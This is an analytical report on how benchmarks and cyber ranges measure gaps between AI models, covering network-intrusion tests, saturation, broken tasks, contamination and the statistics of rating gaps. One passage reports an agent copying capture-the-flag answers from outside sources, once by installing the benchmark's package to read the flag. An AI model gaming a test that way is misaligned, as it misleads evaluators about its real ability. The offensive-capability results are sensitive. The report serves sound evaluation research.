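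The most important limitation is that the range has no security team. A competent team would have plenty of time to notice something during a run of 15 or 42 hours. A range with active defenders might also show a smaller gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because evasion is the one skill in Irregular's results on which Astra was no better than Sol.

AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords and hashes, because it didn't work well with the simulation software. The goal was to obtain a hash. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins.

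Because of the misconfigured router, AISI says, the models in effect began from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already broken in, although they still had no passwords. Zero Energy therefore tested only the second half of an intrusion. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same misconfigured network, the mistake doesn't explain why it failed and the others succeeded.

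Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Irregular's and AISI's assessments seem to conflict, but both can be right if Irregular's targets were harder. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had no success against "fully hardened targets", while AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy, which had Credential Guard off and nobody on duty, could have been hardened further.

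### Tests on which open models kept up

Open-weight models performed well in A Security's November 2026 test, which used web applications built for the test, so new, unseen tasks do not always expose weaknesses in these models.

A Security generated the applications and their flaws for this test with an open-source generator called ARENA, so no model could have seen them in training. To make the attacks realistic, the company gave the applications firewalls, rate limits, and unlinked pages. Each lab contained 14 flaws, and every model worked through the same 100 leads in each of three runs.

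DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, and the four other closed models did worse. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once over its three runs.

The test had only 14 flaws, so first place (93%, or 13 flaws) and second place (86%, or 12) differ by a single flaw, which equals a gap of 134 Elo points. The test is good evidence that the two Chinese models can match these closed models on this kind of work, but weak evidence that either is better.

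GPT-5.6 Sol led on a 32-step network attack, but it was among the closed models that found fewer web flaws than a cheap open-weight model.

The test's design helps explain this. A Security's own system gave the models one lead at a time, so they didn't have to plan a long attack or keep track of what they had found on a machine ten steps earlier. AISI found the same contrast with GLM-5.2, which kept up on short tasks but stalled on the range. The choice of rivals also mattered, because A Security tested models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 on exploit development.

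Vals AI's results on simulated networks are harder to explain this way, because open models have usually struggled with network attacks. DeepSeek reached 73% there and a restricted-access OpenAI cyber model reached 81%, which implies a rating gap of about 80 points. If it holds up, that lead is real but small compared with the differences on ExploitBench or The Last Ones.

GLM-5.3 can look like a leading model or a distant follower, depending on the test. It finished within one flaw of first place in A Security's test and close behind Mythos Preview in Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, but it completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks.

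### Secrecy and difficulty

Some of the largest gaps in these cases are on public tests. Kimi K3, for example, never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, a public test whose tasks its developer could have studied in advance. These cases therefore don't support the common view that a gap on a private test is generally a sign that the weaker model had learned the public tests' answers.

Sorting the results by secrecy and difficulty makes the pattern easier to see:

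| | Tasks that leading models mostly solve | Tasks that many strong models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Mathematics tests: GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.8 | ExploitBench: GLM-5.2 142 points behind Opus 4.8 |
| Private or newly made | A Security's web labs: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 level with the best closed model tested, or ahead | PortBench: GLM-5.2 134 points behind Opus 4.8 |

The gaps appear in the right-hand column, whether or not the tasks are secret. This suggests that difficulty separates the models more than secrecy does. The comparison is rough because the four cells cover different subjects and the web labs involve different models. SWE-Bench Verified also doesn't fit the pattern well, because Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 138 points there even though both models solve most of the tasks.

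Keeping a test private may still affect the gap between models. Opus 4.6 leads GLM-5.2 by about 90 points more on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. That difference would be consistent with GLM-5.2 having an unfair advantage on the public test, or with rewriting a whole program being harder than repairing part of one. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need public and private tasks of the same kind and difficulty, and none of the comparisons above matches tasks on both.

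## What makes a public benchmark hide a gap?

Two models of different ability can tie on a public benchmark because its tasks are too easy, or because some of them are broken. The weaker model may have trained on the tasks, or its developer may have published only the favourable results. The tasks may also be too short to show how small errors add up. Evaluators can often tell these causes apart by running other tests, because each cause would produce different results.

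### Scores near the ceiling

The curve of the one-parameter model (1PL) is steep in the middle and almost flat at the top, so a 200-point lead produces a large difference in scores on a test of medium difficulty but a very small one on an easy test. The last column shows how many equally hard tasks an evaluator would need for the difference in scores to be twice its standard error.

| Weaker model's rating above the tasks' | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Difference in percentage points | Tasks needed |
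|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 76% | 26 | about 26 |
| 400 points | 91% | 97% | 6 | about 120 |
| 600 points | 97% | 99% | 2 | about 370 |
| 800 points | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.7 | about 1,100 |

A test is saturated when the models being compared solve nearly all of its questions. The 30-question OTIS-AIME could detect a 200-point lead between two models that solve about half of the questions, but not between two that solve nearly all of them.

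SWE-bench Verified was always likely to saturate. According to Epoch AI, the people who checked its tasks estimated that an engineer who knew the code could fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. They estimated that only three of the 500 tasks would take more than four hours. Some security tests are easier still. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every model solved three tasks in the Intercode collection in every version tested.

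If saturation is the cause, the gap should appear when the evaluator adds harder tasks of the same kind, even if those tasks are public.

### Broken tasks

Some benchmarks stop separating models at scores well below 100%, because no honest solution can pass the remaining tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a model that fixes the problem but chooses another name fails.

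Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which looks like a gain of 61 rating points. On the other 418 tasks alone, the same results would be a rise from 89.6% to 96.8%, or 217 points, so the broken tasks would have hidden more than two thirds of the improvement.

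This ceiling isn't firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A broken task can therefore favour a model that has seen the solution over one that programs better but hasn't seen it.

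OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human review found 200 broken tasks out of 731 (27.4%), and that a team of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

The best model scored 80.3%, but no model could have scored above 65.9% if all 249 broken tasks were impossible. This is partly because some broken tasks are too lenient. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, where the tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Lenient tests also hide a gap between models, because the weaker model gets credit for work it didn't finish.

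In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), engineers and AI agents fixed or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The faults had made the benchmark look harder than it was, and after the repair the leading systems solved almost all of the remaining tasks. Only a subset of hard tasks still separated them.

Security benchmarks have similar faults. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found that 26 of the 210 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a collection of past competition puzzles, had problems such as missing files.

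An evaluator can tell a broken task from a hard one by asking an engineer who hasn't seen the reference solution to write a correct solution, then running the hidden tests on it. If the tests reject it, the task is broken.

### Old tasks and new ones

Contamination is harder to detect, because a model gets full marks whether it memorized the solution or worked it out. Researchers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained models on exact benchmark tasks and saw large gains that often disappeared on slightly different tasks in the same codebase. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes contamination from tuning, in which a developer trains a model on similar tasks without using the test itself. Tuning can also raise a score by more than the model's ability improves.

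Contamination hides a gap only if it helps the weaker model more. If it helps both equally, their scores are too high but the gap remains. This may have happened in the main experiment on security tasks. In 2025, Lee and colleagues entered AI agents in five live capture-the-flag competitions, whose challenges were not yet public. They compared the results with those on NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges date from 2017 to 2023.

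| Model | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions | Fall in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.9% | 7.1% | 170 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 6.3% | 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 5.1% | 151 |

Success rates fell by more than half on the new puzzles, but the order of the models stayed the same. GPT-4.1's implied lead over Claude was 80 points on the old puzzles and 61 on the new ones, so the old benchmark wasn't hiding a larger gap between these models. All three models are now outdated, and the result may not hold for current ones.

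The live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues judged the two sets broadly comparable using difficulty weights from a competition-rating site, but they call the weights a coarse measure and say they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination.

Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the puzzles. The models solved 35 of 360 instead of 49, a drop they attribute largely to contamination. But chance could explain a difference of that size, and the instruction may have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

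An agent can also find the answers during the test. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 63 cases of the agent copying a flag from an outside source. In one, it installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag in it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that such logs, unlike a comparison of scores, can show which solutions a model worked out itself.

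### The same task in disguise

Researchers can keep difficulty constant by rewriting a public task so that it looks unfamiliar but has the same solution. Honarvar and colleagues, one of whom works at AISI, did this with 16 security puzzles and tested nine models in 13 configurations. Renaming everything in the code made little difference to the models' performance. Models that relied on familiar names to recognise the puzzles should have done much worse, so this is evidence against shallow memorisation.

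Heavier changes lowered the scores. Models solved 95% of the puzzles after Honarvar and colleagues inserted irrelevant conditions into the code, 64% after they combined four kinds of insertion, and 28% after they ran the code through an obfuscation tool. But heavily disguised code is harder for anyone to read, so these drops don't prove that the models had memorised the originals. The researchers chose puzzles that strong models could already solve reliably, and models might rely more on memory for harder ones.

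In programming, renaming mattered much more. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it. Of these changes, renaming had the largest effect.

| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks | Fall in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 50 |
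| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 101 |

The Gemini result comes from only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it isn't comparable with the others. Among the other three, DeepSeek's open-weight Chinese model lost the least. Its implied lead over GPT-5.4 mini grew from 193 points to 224, whereas we would expect it to shrink if contamination mainly inflated Chinese models' scores. DeepSeek's model also took more than twice as many actions on the rewritten tasks as on the originals, so it may have made up for unfamiliar names by searching more.

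Chen and colleagues checked whether rewriting itself makes a task harder. They applied the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini, and the model scored 17.27% on both versions. This is the right control, but the sample is small, and a drop of 81 rating points, as on the older tasks, would have reduced the number solved only from 19 to about 13.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more recent case. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares its score on 89 programming tasks with its score on modified versions that have different requirements or starting code. Kimi's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the modified ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Kimi's implied Elo lead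 over DeepSeek shrank from 87 points to 42. This comparison has no control like Chen and colleagues', so the scores may have fallen because the modified tasks are harder.

### When a model recites the test

Memorisation is easier to prove when a model writes out something it could only have learned from the test. One task in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asks for a harmonisation in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found signs of hidden rules in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for the earlier Kimi K3.

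The clearest evidence comes from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. After answering one question from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, it went on to write out the next four questions in order, including a spelling mistake from the original. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval along with the reference solutions.

The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of four models. But the lower average doesn't measure its ability, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7% only because 96.3% of the questions had leaked, and it solved all the others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved about 86% of the questions counted as not leaked, compared with 91%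 of the full set. Some of that 86% may have come from undetected leaks, but the reversed ranking is not good evidence that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

Models can guess details of a benchmark task without having memorised them, so a test of recall also needs a comparison with tasks from outside the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work in which models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of outside tasks. The evidence of memorisation is the difference between these rates.

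### Choosing which results to publish

Leaving out a model's worst results can turn a deficit into a lead. DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 4.8 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6 on the nine tests in CAISI's May 2026 results, but 1.8 points above it on V4 Pro's best five, which are all in science or mathematics.

Suppose a model is truly 5 percentage points behind its rival on average, but the difference varies from benchmark to benchmark with a standard deviation of 6 points. Its developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the most favourable:

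| Benchmarks published | Average difference from the rival |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 5 points behind |
| Best 10 | 0.4 points behind |
| Best 5 | 2.3 points ahead |

The variation could be noise or real differences between subjects. If it is noise, another evaluator who repeats the five published tests should find the model about 5 points behind again. If the model really is better at those five subjects, it will keep its lead on them but do worse on the 15 benchmarks that the developer left out. Repeating a published score is therefore a poor check for selective reporting, and a suite chosen in advance, as CAISI's was, is a better one.

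In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) writes that a reader who looked only at published benchmarks in September 2026 might have concluded that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for coding agents, ahead of GPT-6. Marie doubts this and complains that such results come with very little information about how the developers ran the tests.

Developers can also leave out some of a benchmark's tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic excluded problems with signs of memorisation from its main SWE-bench results for Claude Opus 4.7. That is a sensible precaution against contamination, but the score covers a different set of tasks from a rival's score on the full benchmark.

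### Long chains of steps

If each step of a network attack succeeds or fails independently, and one failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is the chance of passing one step raised to the power of the number of steps. A model that passes 98% of steps then has a 52% chance of finishing a 32-step attack (0.98^32). At 94% per step, the chance is only 14%.

| Steps in the task | Model with 98% per step | Model with 94% per step | Implied gap |
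|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% | 198 |
| 8 | 85% | 61% | 225 |
| 32 | 52% | 14% | 335 |

The models score almost the same on single steps because both are close to the maximum. The gap between them grows from 4 percentage points on single steps to 38 on the long attack.

This simple model fits the results from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, fairly well. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, which implies that it passes each step about 95.8% of the time. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, which implies about 99.3%. At those rates, Kimi K3 should finish about 25% of its attempts and the American models about 80%. Kimi K3 finished one in ten and the American models six or seven in ten, perhaps because the later steps are harder, though ten attempts are too few to tell.

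The steps in a real task aren't independent. A model can retry a failed step or find a way around it, and an early mistake can cause trouble much later. Some steps may need a skill the model lacks. If one of those is the problem, most attempts should stop at that step, whereas a generally unreliable model should fail at different steps on different attempts.

AISI asked whether GLM-5.2 lacked a security skill or couldn't sustain a long plan, and even a common stopping point doesn't settle that question. One way to find out would be to start the model at the step where it stalled, with the earlier work done and clearly summarised. If it still fails, it probably lacks the skill, but if it succeeds, the length of the attack was probably the problem.

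Scoring each stage of a task also helps reveal gaps. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) divided ten security challenges into checkpoints and tested ten models on them. The best model completed only 35% of the checkpoints on average. Models did worst on challenges that required them to make unusual discoveries and adapt over a long task. Checkpoints can show where a model stopped, but when a challenge requires both discovery and adaptation, they don't show which one stopped the model.

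### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude's answers?

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, might produce a model that does better on standard benchmarks than on harder security tests. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain Kimi K3's weak exploit results. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few working exploits. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' filters for their tests, so the tests measured a skill Moonshot could hardly have copied.

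The explanation fits the security results, but it is The Decoder's inference rather than a finding by either institute. It also can't fully explain why Kimi K3 is behind, because filters against hacking requests wouldn't remove mathematics from the training data, and the model is far behind in mathematics too. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%. That is a gap of about 460 rating points, larger than the 330 implied by ExploitBench.

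A broader version of the theory is that distillation copies the form of good answers better than the ability to solve new, hard problems. The mathematics result is consistent with this, but also with Kimi K3 simply being a weaker model, since any weaker model would fall behind on hard tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly explains some of the model's gains but nowhere near all of them, and attributes many to its size of 2.8 trillion parameters.

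To test this properly, a researcher would train two copies of the same model, one on another model's answers and one on the same number of tasks from a different source, then compare them on easy and hard problems. If the theory is right, the distilled copy should do better relative to the other copy on the easy problems than on the hard ones.

### Separating secrecy from difficulty

None of the comparisons in the previous section could separate the effects of secrecy and difficulty. Contamination may also matter more on harder tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that excluding contaminated cases from Multi-SWE-bench lowered the success rates of the ten leading systems by about 20% on easy bugs and 40% on medium ones, in relative terms.

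An evaluator can have the same experts write a large set of tasks, then publish a random half with solutions, so that the public and private halves are about equally hard on average. Once developers have trained new models, the evaluator tests them on both halves. If one model leads another by 150 points on each half, secrecy isn't causing the gap. If it leads by 60 points on the public half and 150 on the private half, exposure to the public tasks has probably hidden 90 points of the gap.

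*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes a programming benchmark that could support such a test. It has 100 tasks written by experts, and 76 of them are private. The comparison would be fair only if the public and private tasks are equally hard, and even then 100 tasks are too few. For two models that solve about half the tasks, the change in their rating gap between public and private tasks would have a margin of error of about ±225 points. Detecting a change of 90 points would take about 230 public tasks and 230 private ones.

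Live competitions could provide a similar test for security. Organisers hold hundreds every year, and solutions to many of the puzzles soon appear online. An evaluator could test each model on puzzles released just before and just after its training data ends, using the same competition series to keep the difficulty roughly constant. A model that does much better on the earlier puzzles has probably learned from the published solutions.

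## How sure can we be that a rating gap is real?

CAISI publishes a 95% confidence interval for each rating but not for the gap between two ratings. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on the gap is the square root of the sum of the two ratings' squared margins. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each have a margin of 28 points, so the margin on their 460-point gap is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. If the one-parameter model (1PL) is right, a gap of 460 ± 40 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are between 11 and 18 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

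The same calculation gives these intervals for the other neighbouring pairs in CAISI's May 2026 ratings:

| Comparison | Gap | Range | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.6 | 261 ± 39 | 222 to 300 | 3.6 to 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 over DeepSeek V4 Pro | 199 ± 39 | 160 to 238 | 2.5 to 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro over GPT-5.4 mini | 51 ± 54 | −3 to 105 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

The last range includes zero, so we can't be sure which of those two models is stronger. It is probably DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the ratings of two equally good models would differ by at least 51 points about 6% of the time.

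Checking whether two published intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether a rating gap is real. For example, two ratings that are 50 points apart, each with a margin of 28, have overlapping intervals, but the gap between them is 50 ± 40, which excludes zero.

A long list of ratings creates the opposite danger, that some gaps will look real by chance. The 35 models in CAISI's fit form 595 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about 30 of those pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correcting for the 36 possible comparisons. For two models that each have a 28-point margin of error, the simplest correction for 595 comparisons would raise the smallest convincing gap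 from 40 points to about 80. A reader who chose one pair before seeing the ratings doesn't need the correction.

### Two models, one set of tasks

The errors in CAISI's ratings are probably not independent, because the models took mostly the same tasks. If the fit overestimates a task's difficulty, it slightly overrates every model that attempted the task, and this shared error cancels out of the gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the difference between two benchmark scores that also works for ratings:

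margin on the gap = √(A² + B² − 2 × r × A × B)

A and B are the two margins, and r is the correlation between the errors.

| Correlation between errors | GPT-5.5 over DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro over GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 ± 40 | 51 ± 54 |
| 0.25 | 460 ± 34 | 51 ± 47 |
| 0.5 | 460 ± 28 | 51 ± 40 |

A correlation of just 0.12 would be enough to put DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.4 mini at the 95% level. CAISI doesn't publish the correlations, so outsiders can't tell whether this one is that high. Miller recommends that evaluators publish the difference for each pair of models, with its standard error and the correlation.

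An evaluator who has the result for every task can compare two models directly. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50. These totals could come from very different results:

| | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models mostly solve the same tasks | 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 | 10 ± 7 percentage points |
| Successes are unrelated | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 ± 14 percentage points |

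Only the first result, 12 against 2, shows that A is better. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the tasks that both models solved or both failed. It calculates how often two equally good models would split the remaining tasks at least this unevenly. That would happen about 1% of the time for 12 against 2 and about 20% for 30 against 20. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses this test because the precision of a paired comparison depends on how many results differ, not on the size of the benchmark.

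A rating gap can be real even when its size is very uncertain. Under the 1PL model, a 12-to-2 split implies a gap of 311 points, but with only 14 tasks, the margin of error is roughly 260 points either way.

The usual confidence intervals also become unreliable on small tests. *Position* (2025), which covers tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, simulated paired comparisons and found that these intervals contained the true difference much less often than they should. It recommends a paired Bayesian method, which calculates a range of plausible differences from the results and a starting assumption.

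### More attempts or more tasks?

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. This reduces the uncertainty from variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty from the evaluator's choice of tasks.

Miller works out an example in which a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks. Two attempts at each task cut the variance of the score by a third, and four attempts cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. For a benchmark with 41 tasks, like ExploitBench, this gives:

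| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 7.8 percentage points |
| 41 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 41 | Unlimited | 4.5 |
| 410 | 1 | 2.5 |

Attempting 41 tasks ten times each takes as many runs as attempting 410 tasks once each, but the error is twice as large. Even with unlimited attempts, the 41 tasks would give no more information than 123 tasks attempted once each.

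In Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, each model's 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws. Even if an analyst wrongly treated them as 410 separate tasks, the 23-point gap would have a margin of error of about 71 points.

Measuring a gap more precisely does not always require more tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, so an evaluator can measure it as precisely as they like by repeating those questions enough times. Generalized accuracy is the model's performance on all questions of the same kind, and measuring it precisely requires more questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes results from 22 models,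 notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Generalized accuracy is the more useful measure for security, because real attackers don't restrict themselves to the flaws included in a benchmark. CAISI doesn't say which kind of uncertainty its rating intervals describe. If the 28-point margins cover only variation between attempts, they are too narrow for claims about hacking or general capability beyond the tests.

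To find out whether extra attempts are worthwhile, an evaluator can separate the variation across repeated answers to the same question from the variation between questions. NIST gives an example from two sets of reasoning questions on which the models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but found some questions much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, they answered each question less consistently, and the questions varied less in difficulty. Extra attempts would therefore help more on the fallacy questions, while extra questions would help more on the table problems.

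### When there are only a few results

Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The usual formula for a standard error is √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. With no successes, the formula gives zero, even though 41 failures don't prove that the model could never succeed.

The 7% upper limit given earlier for Kimi K3's exploits avoids this mistake. When no attempt succeeds, such a limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so an evaluator would need to test about 300 flaws without a success to lower it to 1%.

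Results from the cyber range The Last Ones are even less precise. UK AISI and CAISI reported ten attempts for Kimi K3 and for each of the two most reliable American models:

| Successful attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3) | 0.3% to 45% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

The intervals for one success and seven successes overlap, but two equally good models would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. For one success against six, the figure is about 6%. The American models are therefore very likely better at this range, but we can't tell by how much. One success against seven is consistent with a rating gap anywhere from under 100 points to over 900.

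These intervals also apply to only one network, The Last Ones. A hundred more runs on it would narrow them, but we still wouldn't know how the models compare on a network with different weaknesses.

### Why Kimi K3's rating is less certain

Kimi K3's cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, so its confidence interval is wider than the other models'. UK AISI and CAISI published the interval only as a bar on a chart, but the 1PL model gives an idea of how wide it should be. If the difficulties are known, the 95% margin in Elo points is about

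340 / √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all the tasks)

A task gives the most information about a model's rating when the model has a 50% chance of solving it, because the information is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is that chance. Tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails add little.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. If each of the 41 flaws counted as a single task with a 32% chance of success, the margin of error on its rating would be about 114 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall rating has a margin of error of 28 points. By the same formula, an evaluator would get that margin from about 590 tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving.

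The margin of error depends heavily on how the fit treats ExploitBench's flags. If the fit counted all 656 flags as separate tasks, Kimi K3's margin of error would shrink from 114 points to 28, even though the model was tested on the same number of flaws. That would be too narrow, because flags from the same flaw are not independent.

Neither figure accounts for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking than at browser exploits. Results for other models suggest that this could matter. The implied rating gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differs by 155 points between ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, and GLM-5.2's distance from those two models differs by 88 and 66 points. Some of these differences are due to chance. If variation between kinds of task adds an independent margin of error of 100 points to Kimi K3's rating, its total margin rises from 114 to about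 152 points.

### Can the method cope with 35 models?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether item response theory (IRT) still works when, as in CAISI's fit, there are few models and many tasks. They took realistic task properties and distributions of ability from six widely used AI benchmarks, then used three common IRT models to generate artificial grids of successes and failures. Because they had chosen the abilities and difficulties themselves, they could check how well a fit recovered them. They did this under 18,000 conditions with four estimation tools:

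- Marginal maximum likelihood treats the models' abilities as draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over them to estimate the tasks' properties.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) generates many sets of plausible abilities and difficulties, whose spread measures the uncertainty.
- Variational inference replaces that lengthy sampling with a simpler approximation, which is faster to calculate.
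- A neural pseudo-Siamese estimator uses a neural network with one branch for the models and another for the tasks.

Jiang and colleagues found that the classical tools can become impractical on large benchmarks. The tools that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there are few models, or when the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve. The abilities of AI models may well not follow one, since leading models and their cheaper versions can form separate clusters.

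Zhou, Huang and colleagues introduced the neural estimator in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025). *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) points out that they judged it, and the methods they compared it with, by the accuracy of the best estimates and the reliability of the rankings. They did not check whether the methods gave trustworthy intervals. An evaluator who uses such a tool to publish a rating gap needs to check the intervals separately.

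The warning about rankings applies only partly to CAISI. In a 1PL fit, AI models that have attempted all the same tasks rank by the weighted number they solved, so poor estimates of task difficulty can change the gaps between their ratings but not their order. In more complicated IRT models, poor estimates can change the order too, because these models must also estimate how strongly each task should count.

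Rating gaps are less certain for models with missing results, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K3, because their ratings depend on the estimated difficulty of the tasks they did attempt. With 35 models, the estimate of a single task's difficulty has a margin of error of at least 115 points, compared with about 22 points with 1,000 models. These errors partly average out over hundreds of tasks, but Kimi K3 attempted only 41.

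Even 35 may overstate the amount of evidence, because models from the same developer tend to be similar. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard, but they came from only 50 combinations of model family and size.

The choice of fitting method can also increase or reduce a gap. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* avoids joint maximum likelihood, which estimates model abilities and task difficulties together, because some of its errors persist however much data there is. With only two models, joint maximum likelihood doubles the true gap, however many tasks they attempt. With 35 models, the excess would be about 3%, or 13 points of a 460-point gap.

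Bayesian fits can have the opposite problem. They often start by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one logit. The rating of a model with as little evidence as Kimi K3 would then move about 10% of the way towards the average, so a rating that should be 300 points above the average would come out about 30 points too low.

CAISI hasn't said which tool it uses. It could test its method by treating the published ratings and difficulties as true, simulating results for 35 models with the same results missing, and fitting the ratings again to the simulated data. If the known rating gaps don't reappear, or if the intervals contain them much less than 95% of the time, the method needs changing. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Jiang and colleagues' simulations as a reason to run such checks.

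### When one ability is not enough

An interval from a 1PL fit assumes that the 1PL model is correct. It measures chance variation around a single ability for each AI model. It doesn't account for the possibility that cybersecurity involves several abilities, or for differences in test setup, such as token budgets.

Mythos Preview has an implied lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and a deficit on CTF-Archive, which average to a lead of about 39 points. Thousands more tasks of these two kinds could make that average very precise, but it would still be weak evidence of which model leads on a third kind of task.

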